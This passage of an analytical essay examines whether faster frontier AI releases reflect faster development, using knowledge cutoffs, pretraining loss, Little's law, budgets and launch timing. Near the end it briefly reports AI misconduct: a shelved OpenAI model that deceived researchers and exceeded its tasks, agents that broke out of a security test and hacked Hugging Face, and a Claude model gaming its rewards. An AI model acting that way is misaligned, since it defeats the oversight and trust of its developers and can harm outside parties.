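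DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2-Exp fall between a new base model and an update. For each, DeepSeek continued pretraining the old base, using about 6 per cent as much text as V3 had received. It did this for V3.1 so that the model could handle longer documents, and for V3.2-Exp to switch to a way of looking back over earlier text that takes less compute. This option matters for OpenAI and Anthropic too, because continued pretraining can change a base model's knowledge and ability without a run from scratch.

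From V3 to V4, DeepSeek launched a model every 60.5 days on average, but those two base models came 484 days apart. That is about twice the 234 days between V2, launched on 6 May 2024, and V3. V4 was also a larger model to build, with 1.6 trillion parameters compared with V3's 671 billion.

Google discloses less, but the short model card it publishes with each model lists what the model derives from. According to these cards, Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's 238-day interval before Gemini 3 Pro therefore ended with a new base model, and the 93-day interval after it ended with an update. Google's lower median interval in 2026 is based entirely on that one update.

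### The GPT-5 series

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and five numbered successors by April 2026, the last being GPT-5.5. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, an article in The Next Web, claims in its headline that OpenAI had not fully retrained a base model since GPT-4.5, but gives no source. If the claim is right, OpenAI built GPT-5 and every version up to GPT-5.4 without a full new pretraining run. Those models may still have different bases, because OpenAI could have continued pretraining an old one between releases, as DeepSeek did.

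OpenAI's launch post did not repeat the claim. It described GPT-5.5's skills, speed and safeguards, and mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence" at a press briefing. Brockman had also said in an interview that he thought of the model, code-named Spud, as a new pretrain. His remark supports The Next Web's claim about GPT-5.5 but does not address the models before it.

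OpenAI's developer documentation offers a further clue, the knowledge cutoff, which is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing.

| Model | Launched | Knowledge cutoff | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 30 Sep 2024 | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 30 Sep 2024 | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 31 Aug 2025 | $1.75 / $14 |
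| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 31 Aug 2025 | $1.75 / $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 31 Aug 2025 | $2.50 / $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 1 Dec 2025 | $5 / $30 |

OpenAI moved the knowledge cutoff forward by eleven months between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Post-training can teach a model some recent facts, but a change that large takes a lot of newer text, so OpenAI must have done some new pretraining for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 launched 28 days after GPT-5.1, so that work must have begun well before GPT-5.1 came out. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 kept GPT-5.2's cutoff, which is consistent with both being updates to the same base model.

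Outside analysts disagree about whether GPT-5.2 had a wholly new base. Those who think so point to its new knowledge cutoff and a 40 per cent price rise, which may mean the model is larger and costs more to run. They also cite a test in which an analyst asked OpenAI's models for the dates of recent deaths. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were all unusually inaccurate about late 2023, as one would expect of models built on the same base, and GPT-5.2 was not. Those who disagree cite leaks and press reports that OpenAI struggled with pretraining through 2025 and had no successful new base until GPT-5.5.

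Price is the weakest of these clues, because companies change prices for commercial reasons and newer chips can make a large model cheaper to run. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol's September price as $4 and $20, less than its predecessor GPT-5.5 cost at launch.

### Perplexity as a test of the base

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that bear directly on the question. The quality of a model's pretraining shows in how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test set, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

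log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The result is also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.904), or about 40 per cent, and 0.761 means about 47 per cent.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the base model's loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The loss should therefore stay the same from one release to the next if a laboratory only repeats post-training, so a change means the laboratory has done some new pretraining.

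Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare this measure and use it in shared safety standards. In the figures that 机器之心 quotes, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both score about 0.904, and o3 scores 0.902. This fits the common view that OpenAI built o1 and o3 by post-training GPT-4o's base model. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made with a larger pretraining run, scores 0.876.

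Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, similar scores for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, and improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. On this reading, if GPT-5.2 did have a new base, that base was hardly better at this test than its predecessors. The improvement at GPT-5.3 conflicts with the idea that OpenAI did no new pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

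Continued pretraining could reconcile most of this evidence. OpenAI might have continued training an old base on newer text for GPT-5.2, pretrained it further for GPT-5.3 and made its first fully new large base for GPT-5.5. This guess fits the cutoffs, the perplexity figures and The Next Web's headline, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

This way of identifying base models can also be unreliable. OpenAI measured its models on a small set of its own code, so a model that saw more code in pretraining could improve more on this test than elsewhere. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible.

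OpenAI released new base models at shorter intervals in 2026, whether or not GPT-5.2 had one. According to The Next Web, new bases came with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 420 days apart. If GPT-5.2 also had a new base, the intervals were 287 and 133 days. GPT-6 Astra came 133 days after GPT-5.5. Its base was probably also new, since OpenAI credited the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and charged 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

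The average interval between OpenAI's major releases shortened only slightly, from 70 days between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 to 66.5 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Release dates therefore understate the change in how often OpenAI produced new base models, whereas they overstate it for DeepSeek. The evidence for that change at OpenAI is thin because it consists of one or two short intervals and an inference about GPT-6.

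Those base models also began improving faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's released models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The fit cannot show whether better methods, more computing power or AI assistance caused the speed-up.

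### Which Claude models had new pretraining

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The table gives the values 机器之心 lists for models Anthropic had made available. The losses can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies test on different text. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

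| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 update | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

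The three Sonnet models have practically the same loss, so Anthropic very probably made them from one base model over eight months. Two separate training runs could reach the same loss by chance, but three are unlikely to.

Fable 5 came out 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8, the shortest interval between major Anthropic releases. Fable 5's loss matches that of Mythos Preview, which dates from two months earlier, so its base model was probably at least two months old. The 12 days therefore measure only the time between the two launches.

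Fable 5.1 is harder to classify. Its loss is only 0.002 below that of Fable 5, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that details such as how a lab lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) near the end of training can shift the figure. A little continued pretraining would explain the gap, but so might a small difference in how Anthropic finished or measured the run. The drop from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is 0.011, more than five times as large, and almost certainly reflects new pretraining. Anthropic launched those two models 69 days apart, a very short time to start and finish a new base model, so work on Fable 5.2 almost certainly began before Fable 5.1 came out.

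Kaplan also compared how Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 behaved after they went through post-training as one batch. Each had a larger and stronger base model than the one before. Anthropic launched them over 48 days, but they came from a single round of work.

机器之心's list has no models between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show which models in the long series from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 used new base models. That series makes up much of Anthropic's record of short intervals.

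机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, compared with the flat stretch of the Sonnet models. But loss fell at nearly the same rate before and after Mythos Preview, by about 0.021 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Including Anthropic's strongest unreleased model of November 2026, whose loss is 0.225, roughly doubles the rate since Mythos Preview, to about 0.04 a year.

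### Faster work or smaller tasks

Short intervals between updates could mean that a laboratory works faster or that it launches smaller pieces of work. Suppose a new base takes B days, a round of post-training takes P days, and the laboratory releases k models from each base, doing one job at a time. Then:

average release interval = B/k + P

interval between new bases = B + kP

If a base model takes 180 days and each round of post-training takes 60, a laboratory that releases one model per base launches every 240 days. If it starts to release four models from each base, working no faster than before, it launches every 105 days on average and has a new base every 420. If it keeps to one model per base but does everything twice as fast, launches and new bases both come every 120 days. The launch intervals are similar in these two cases, but the interval between bases is 3.5 times as long in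 the first.

DeepSeek from V2 to V4 resembles the laboratory with smaller tasks. OpenAI in 2026 looks more like the laboratory that works faster, although overlapping projects could produce the same release record.

Updates still count, because post-training is research too and some of the largest recent gains came from it. On Anthropic's version of the index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, which has a larger and better base, scores only 137. Claude's Sonnet models also gained 10.5 points on what seems to be a single base.

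In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models came from better pretraining. Among models with equally good bases, ECI scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent), so about half of the progress came from something else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed laboratories, which the claim about faster releases mostly concerns.

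Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the laboratories' growing focus on reinforcement learning. The acceleration began before AI agents could do much of a laboratory's programming, so a shift towards post-training can produce a real speed-up in progress without much AI assistance.

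The objection therefore supports part of premise 2. A laboratory that completes a round of post-training in half the time has shortened a real development cycle, even if it does not change the base model. Showing that this has happened requires comparing similar rounds, and Anthropic's figures allow one rough comparison. The Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in 249 days at constant loss, or about 15 points a year. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the gain was 4.7 points in 84 days at nearly constant loss, or about 20 points a year. The later rate is about a third faster, but it comes from one interval, and the rounds may have had very different budgets.

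The amount of computing used in a round of post-training also varies. DeepSeek used about 0.2 per cent as much computing for V3's original post-training as for its pretraining. For R1 the share was 5.5 per cent, and for V3.2 DeepSeek reported more than 10 per cent. If other laboratories followed the same path, each update now takes far more computing than an update did in 2024, and a steady interval between updates could hide a large increase in the work done in that time.

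The laboratories have records that would show whether releases are closer together because development is faster or because each release takes less work. The start and end dates of each pretraining run, with the number of chips, would show whether new base models take less time to train or their training runs just overlap more. If laboratories stated what each model derives from, as Google does in its model cards, outsiders could tell updates from new base models without guessing from training-data cutoffs and prices. For post-training, the most useful evidence would be how many days, people and chip-hours a laboratory needed in 2024 to raise a given base model to a given score, and how many it needs to do the same now.

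## Larger budgets and several models in development at once

A laboratory can also release models more often by developing several at once, as in the example of the three staggered teams. Little's law, a theorem from operations research that John Little proved in 1961, gives the size of this effect. It connects three averages for anything that passes through a system, such as customers in a shop:

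number inside = number arriving per hour × hours each one stays

If ten customers arrive every hour and each stays half an hour, the shop holds five on average. In a laboratory, the models pass through development, and the law rearranges to:

releases per year = models in development ÷ development cycle in years

One team with a six-month development cycle releases two models a year. Three teams with the same cycle, starting two months apart, release six. The interval between releases falls from six months to two, although each model still takes six months to develop.

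The law holds however irregular the projects are, but only for averages over a long, steady period. A laboratory that is adding teams isn't in a steady state. If it goes from one team to three in January, releases don't become more frequent until the new teams finish their first models in the summer. They then come three times as often and stay at that rate. An outsider would see a sudden acceleration, though no team had become faster and the laboratory had added the teams half a year earlier. To halve the interval after that, the laboratory would have to double its number of teams or shorten the cycle.

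The models in development at once also include abandoned ones, which never appear on release lists. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model's launch in June 2024, quotes Anthropic's promise to release Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. Anthropic released 3.5 Haiku but never released 3.5 Opus.

### One release record, several possible cycles

Multiplying the average time between launches by the number of models in development gives the development cycle. Anthropic launched five newly named models of all sizes in 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku), or one every 73 days. In 2026 it launched twelve by 6 December, or one every 28 days. These counts include the cheaper lines, so they are broader than the count of major releases.

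| Year | Days per launch | Models in development (assumed) | Implied cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 73 | 3, one for each line | 220 days |
| 2026 | 28 | 4, one for each line | 113 days |
| 2026 | 28 | 8, two for each line | 227 days |
| 2026 | 28 | 12, three for each line | 340 days |

Anthropic's development cycle roughly halved if the company had one model in development for each line in both years, but did not change if it went from developing one generation at a time to two. The launch dates are equally consistent with both possibilities.

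The pretraining losses point to overlapping development of successive models in 2026, since work on Fable 5.2 almost certainly began before Fable 5.1 came out. But development may have overlapped in 2024 too. If six models were in development at once that year, the cycle would have been 439 days, and even with eight in 2026 it would have nearly halved. Nobody outside the companies knows how many projects they ran in either year.

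Product lines are easier to count than projects.

| Company | 2023 | End of 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, Claude Instant | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus, Fable |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | GPT-4o, o1 and a "mini" version of each | Luna, Terra, Sol, Astra |

OpenAI and Anthropic each went from two model lines to four, and OpenAI had all four by the end of 2024. The number of Anthropic's lines grew by a third between 2024 and 2026, while its launches became about two and a half times as frequent, so new lines alone can't explain the increase. Either each line had more models in development or each model took less time to develop.

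Major releases include only a company's leading model, but extra lines still shorten the intervals between them when one line overtakes another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic's middle line, took the lead between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Without it, there would be one interval of 111 days instead of two of 55 and 56. Fable 5 came 12 days after Opus 4.8 because it belonged to a different line. However, the four models in Anthropic's autumn 2026 series shared one round of post-training, so a line is not always a completely separate project.

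### What the money bought

A laboratory can't release models more often just by dividing its existing staff and chips among parallel teams. If the chips are busy throughout the six-month cycle, three teams sharing one team's chips would each need 18 months, and the laboratory would still release 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 models a year. If each model needs the chips for only three of the six months, teams can take turns, and the same chips allow up to four releases a year. To release more than that, the laboratory has to buy more chips.

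The laboratories did buy more computing. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's fourfold annual growth compares with threefold at OpenAI. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing shows $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

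Less is public about how much of this went on research. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computing for training and for serving customers. Of the three, Z.ai spent the largest share of its total on research computing, 58 per cent, so Anthropic's research computing cost less than about $5.6 billion that year. These estimates predate the prospectus.

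OpenAI has published less about its costs but more about its computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a common unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic almost certainly had far fewer than OpenAI.

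Staff numbers are the weakest of these figures. According to Epoch AI's data, which rely on press reports, OpenAI's headcount grew about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold. Since the end of 2023, market-research firms' estimates of OpenAI's staff have been about twice those in the press, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has cautioned against the higher numbers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee at the end of the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters. Dividing the total by $6.6 million gives a staff of about 5,000, and including the last quarter of 2025 would raise that estimate somewhat.

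Larger budgets also pay for larger models, which use chips that could have trained additional ones. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, found that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. A laboratory that followed that trend while its budget grew fourfold a year would have little left for extra training runs beyond what it saved as computing got cheaper.

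Anthropic doesn't seem to have spent its money that way. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, more than most Claude models released in 2026 needed, takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million, so Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for about 70 such runs. Most of the money must have gone to serving customers, to experiments and reinforcement learning, and to unreleased models. Still, a tenth of the quarter's spending would cover seven runs, so the cost of pretraining didn't prevent Anthropic from developing several models at once.

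### Releases per dollar

Spending has grown much faster than the number of releases. The table sets Anthropic's computing bill beside its major releases.

| Period | Spending on computing | Major releases | Spending per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | 3 | $0.14 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 | $1.4 billion |
| January to September 2026 | about $18.9 billion | 5 | $3.8 billion |

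Computing spending per major release was about 26 times as high in 2026 as in 2023. OpenAI's figures also suggest that resources per release grew. Its median interval between releases roughly halved between 2024 and 2026, so it released about twice as often. Over two years, computing spending that triples annually grows ninefold, and a staff that grows 1.7-fold annually nearly triples.

Spending per release is a poor measure of how efficiently Anthropic develops models. By that measure, Anthropic became 26 times worse at making models during the years when AI began to help, which is absurd. Releases differ in how much work they take, and Fable 5.1 is far more capable than Claude 2. Much of the spending goes to answering customers' questions rather than development. The table also matches releases with spending from the same period, although some of the money for a model is spent months before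 its launch.

Larger budgets are enough to explain the doubling in releases. A laboratory with nine times the computing budget and nearly three times the staff could release models twice as often without any help from AI, even if it were managed inefficiently. On a flat budget, the same doubling would have required more efficient work, and AI assistance would be an obvious candidate for the cause. Larger budgets don't rule out a contribution from AI, because a count of releases doesn't measure how much the models improved.

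Budgets don't explain the differences between companies very well, though. At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had roughly as much computing power as OpenAI and very likely more than Anthropic, yet in 2026, up to early December, Anthropic made six major releases and Google made only one that clearly qualifies. Meta also spent heavily and released little. Budgets are a poor guide partly because the big cloud companies' spending is hard to assign to their laboratories. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their combined capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, but that pays for data centres that also serve cloud customers, and some of it is for future capacity. Money makes frequent releases possible, but whether a company uses it that way depends on other decisions.

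### When coding models pay for the chips

A serious objection is that larger budgets and AI assistance are not really rival causes, because AI brings in the money that buys the computing power AI assistants run on. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which makes better AI. OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) went from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, although its accounting produces a higher figure than OpenAI's would. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration may have come from coding agents, AI systems that program on their own, passing a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier,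 Kan and colleagues, 2026) also credits coding and agentic tasks for Anthropic's rise.

The reply does not distinguish between the money a laboratory earns by selling AI and the research work AI does for it. If a company sold an excellent coding model but forbade its own researchers to use it, revenue would still pay for more chips and more teams, and releases would still come closer together. Better AI does speed up AI development in this way, but any successful product can finance its successor. Cowen and Mollick were making the stronger claim that AI itself does part of the work of improving AI.

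The timing also limits how much of the record the revenue loop can explain. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing bill was twice its revenue of $1.163 billion, and investors covered the difference. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.286 billion and its operating loss only $693 million, so customers paid about 96 per cent of its operating costs. Yet most of the fall in Anthropic's median release interval came before 2026, when the company still relied heavily on investors' money.

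This doesn't settle the matter, because investors were partly paying for the coding revenue they expected. Anthropic likewise signed contracts for computing power ahead of its income, and Fried reports $637 billion of such commitments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth in computing power. By the logic of Little's law, teams that Anthropic funded from its 2026 revenue may not deliver their first models until 2027.

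The other half of the reply, that computing power runs the assistants, is harder to answer. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Whatever this use actually costs OpenAI, it takes up chips. An analyst who subtracts the effect of a larger computing budget before looking for the effect of AI assistance will therefore subtract some of that assistance too.

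Suppose a laboratory's research computing rises from 100 units to 120, all 20 extra units go to coding agents, and the laboratory gets 20 per cent more research done. The agents did all the additional work, even though research per unit of computing hasn't changed. Their effect should be measured against what the laboratory would have achieved by using the 20 units for more experiments. If the experiments would have added only 5 per cent, the agents added another 15 percentage points, a gain that the larger budget would not have produced without them. If the experiments would also have added 20 per cent, AI assistance did not speed up the work beyond what the larger budget would have done anyway.

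An outsider can't make that comparison without knowing how a laboratory divides its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how laboratories allocate computing power, what share of their research AI performs, and how they oversee AI agents, and it gives a first snapshot from inside the company. Without such figures, the effects of budgets and AI assistance will probably become harder to separate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve it.

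## Why release dates differ from the dates models are finished

Premise 3 is that release dates track the dates on which laboratories finish their models. Larger budgets and parallel teams affect how many models a laboratory finishes, but its managers decide when, or whether, to launch each one. The finish date is also partly a choice, because a laboratory saves copies of a model during training, called snapshots, and can launch one of them or continue post-training for a few more weeks. A company in a hurry can therefore shorten the wait between training and release, or stop training sooner and accept a smaller improvement.

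### Launches timed against rivals

Four laboratories launched leading models within 24 days in late 2025. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro a day later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI reportedly hurried GPT-5.2 after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" over competition from Google. The declaration can only have changed the launch date, because GPT-5.2's newer training data suggest that work on it began before GPT-5.1 came out in mid-November.

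GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4, the next major release, came 84 days after that. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.2 two weeks later, the intervals would have been 42 and 70 days. Hurrying one launch shortens the interval before it and lengthens the one after it by the same amount, unless the company hurries the next launch too.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026. At least one company probably already had its model ready and chose when to release it. Cowen's 49-day interval ends that day, and a launch one week earlier or later would have made it 42 or 56 days.

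The CODEW counted four model releases in 72 hours in early September 2026. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, reports that Altman agreed everyone was iterating faster and attributed part of the recent burst to people returning from their summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at Notre Dame's business school, did not think so many companies had chosen the same week by coincidence. He thought each was trying to show developers that it was moving at least as fast as the others.

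Noah Faro, who leads technology at the financial start-up Farsight, said that companies can learn about their rivals' plans from rumours and from the availability of computing power, since the laboratories compete for it from the same few cloud providers. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the AI start-up Runpod, said that "model fatigue" had become a real problem and that companies had to keep drawing attention to themselves. According to the same article, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for the stock market. None of the people quoted in it attributed the faster releases to AI assistance, but 新智元 did later that month.

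The dates of major releases also suggest that OpenAI times its launches to follow Anthropic's. Three of OpenAI's five major releases in 2026 came within eight days after one of Anthropic's. GPT-5.5 followed Opus 4.7 by seven days, GPT-6 Astra followed Fable 5.1 by two, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed Fable 5.2 by eight. The eight days after each of Anthropic's six major releases make up 48 of the year's first 340 days, or 14 per cent. If the two companies' dates were unrelated, the chance of three or more of OpenAI's five releases falling in those windows would be about 2 per cent. That figure is too low, because the eight-day window was chosen after looking at the dates. Anthropic, by contrast, never launched a new leading model less than 35 days after OpenAI did.

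A company can answer a rival's launch within a week only if its own model is finished or nearly so. Clusters of launches therefore suggest that some models were already awaiting release. But companies seem to shift release dates by days or a few weeks, while the typical interval between releases is about ten weeks.

Competition affects the broader counts more. On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 within hours of each other. In *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) presented the launches as part of a price war, and 新智元 reported that Opus 5.5 was priced 40 per cent lower than its predecessor. None of these models is a major release under the first table's rule. Chinese laboratories also launch models close together. 新智元 counted four new flagships in the week before the 2026 Spring Festival and another four between 20 and 24 April.

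GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (2026) interprets this as a commercial move. OpenAI had priced the model 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra, and the article argues that a company whose operating loss had reached $10.9 billion in the third quarter needed to show investors that its costs were falling. This is a guess about motive, and the article also gives a more ordinary reason for the date, that OpenAI had spent a month reworking the model after stopping the launch of its predecessor.

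### Models held back or never launched

Anthropic let its staff start using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. This was the company's first such review before wide internal use of a model. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic gave a small group of partners access for defensive security work. It never released Mythos Preview to the general public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision.

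Ordinary customers got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, the general-use version of a newer model that it also offered to trusted partners as Mythos 5. Customers waited 124 days after the release of Opus 4.6 for a model of the Mythos class, while Anthropic's staff had one after 19 days. The 19-day interval doesn't measure development time either, because staff had presumably used Opus 4.6 before its release.

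Some models are never released. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which staff used heavily for programming and for generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Mowshowitz suspected that this score understated Model 2's capability. He suggested that the model might be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might worry that releasing it would do harm or help competitors.

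Holding back Model 2 kept only a small improvement from the public, judging by the ECI figures. The Risk Report covered events up to 15 July, and on 1 September Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, which scored 4.7 points above Fable 5. If Mowshowitz is right about the score, the improvement was larger.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

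That decision changed OpenAI's figures for the whole year. 钛媒体 describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the reworked GPT-6.1. If OpenAI had launched the model on, say, 15 October, its last interval would have been 42 days rather than 75, and its 2026 median 56 days rather than 75. OpenAI would have appeared to speed up sharply between 2025 and 2026, although its researchers would have trained the same model.

### Pauses in training

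GPT-6 Astra was also late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a level no earlier model had reached. It expanded its testing and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

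OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after that announcement and 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the extra precautions, the interval between the two releases might have been as short as 29 days. OpenAI would have needed some of the 27 days for ordinary testing and launch preparations anyway, so the precautions probably delayed the launch by less than that.

Extra testing lengthens the wait between training and release, while a pause in training lengthens development and can also delay a later model than the one being released. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the large paused run only on 28 August, six days before GPT-6 Astra came out. Stricter rules also require more monitoring, which OpenAI estimated takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors.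 In November the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

Nobody could have guessed from Anthropic's launch dates that it was slowing parts of its own training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several interruptions:

- In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, because the model had started to game its rewards.
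- In April it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them as faulty.
- That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning for a time.
- After security incidents came to light in July, it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

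Yet Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June, its two shortest intervals of the year. These models were probably well advanced when the freeze began. The year's longest interval, 84 days, came next, between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A slowdown in training that affected releases only months later would produce this pattern, but a single long interval has many possible causes.

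### Government vetting

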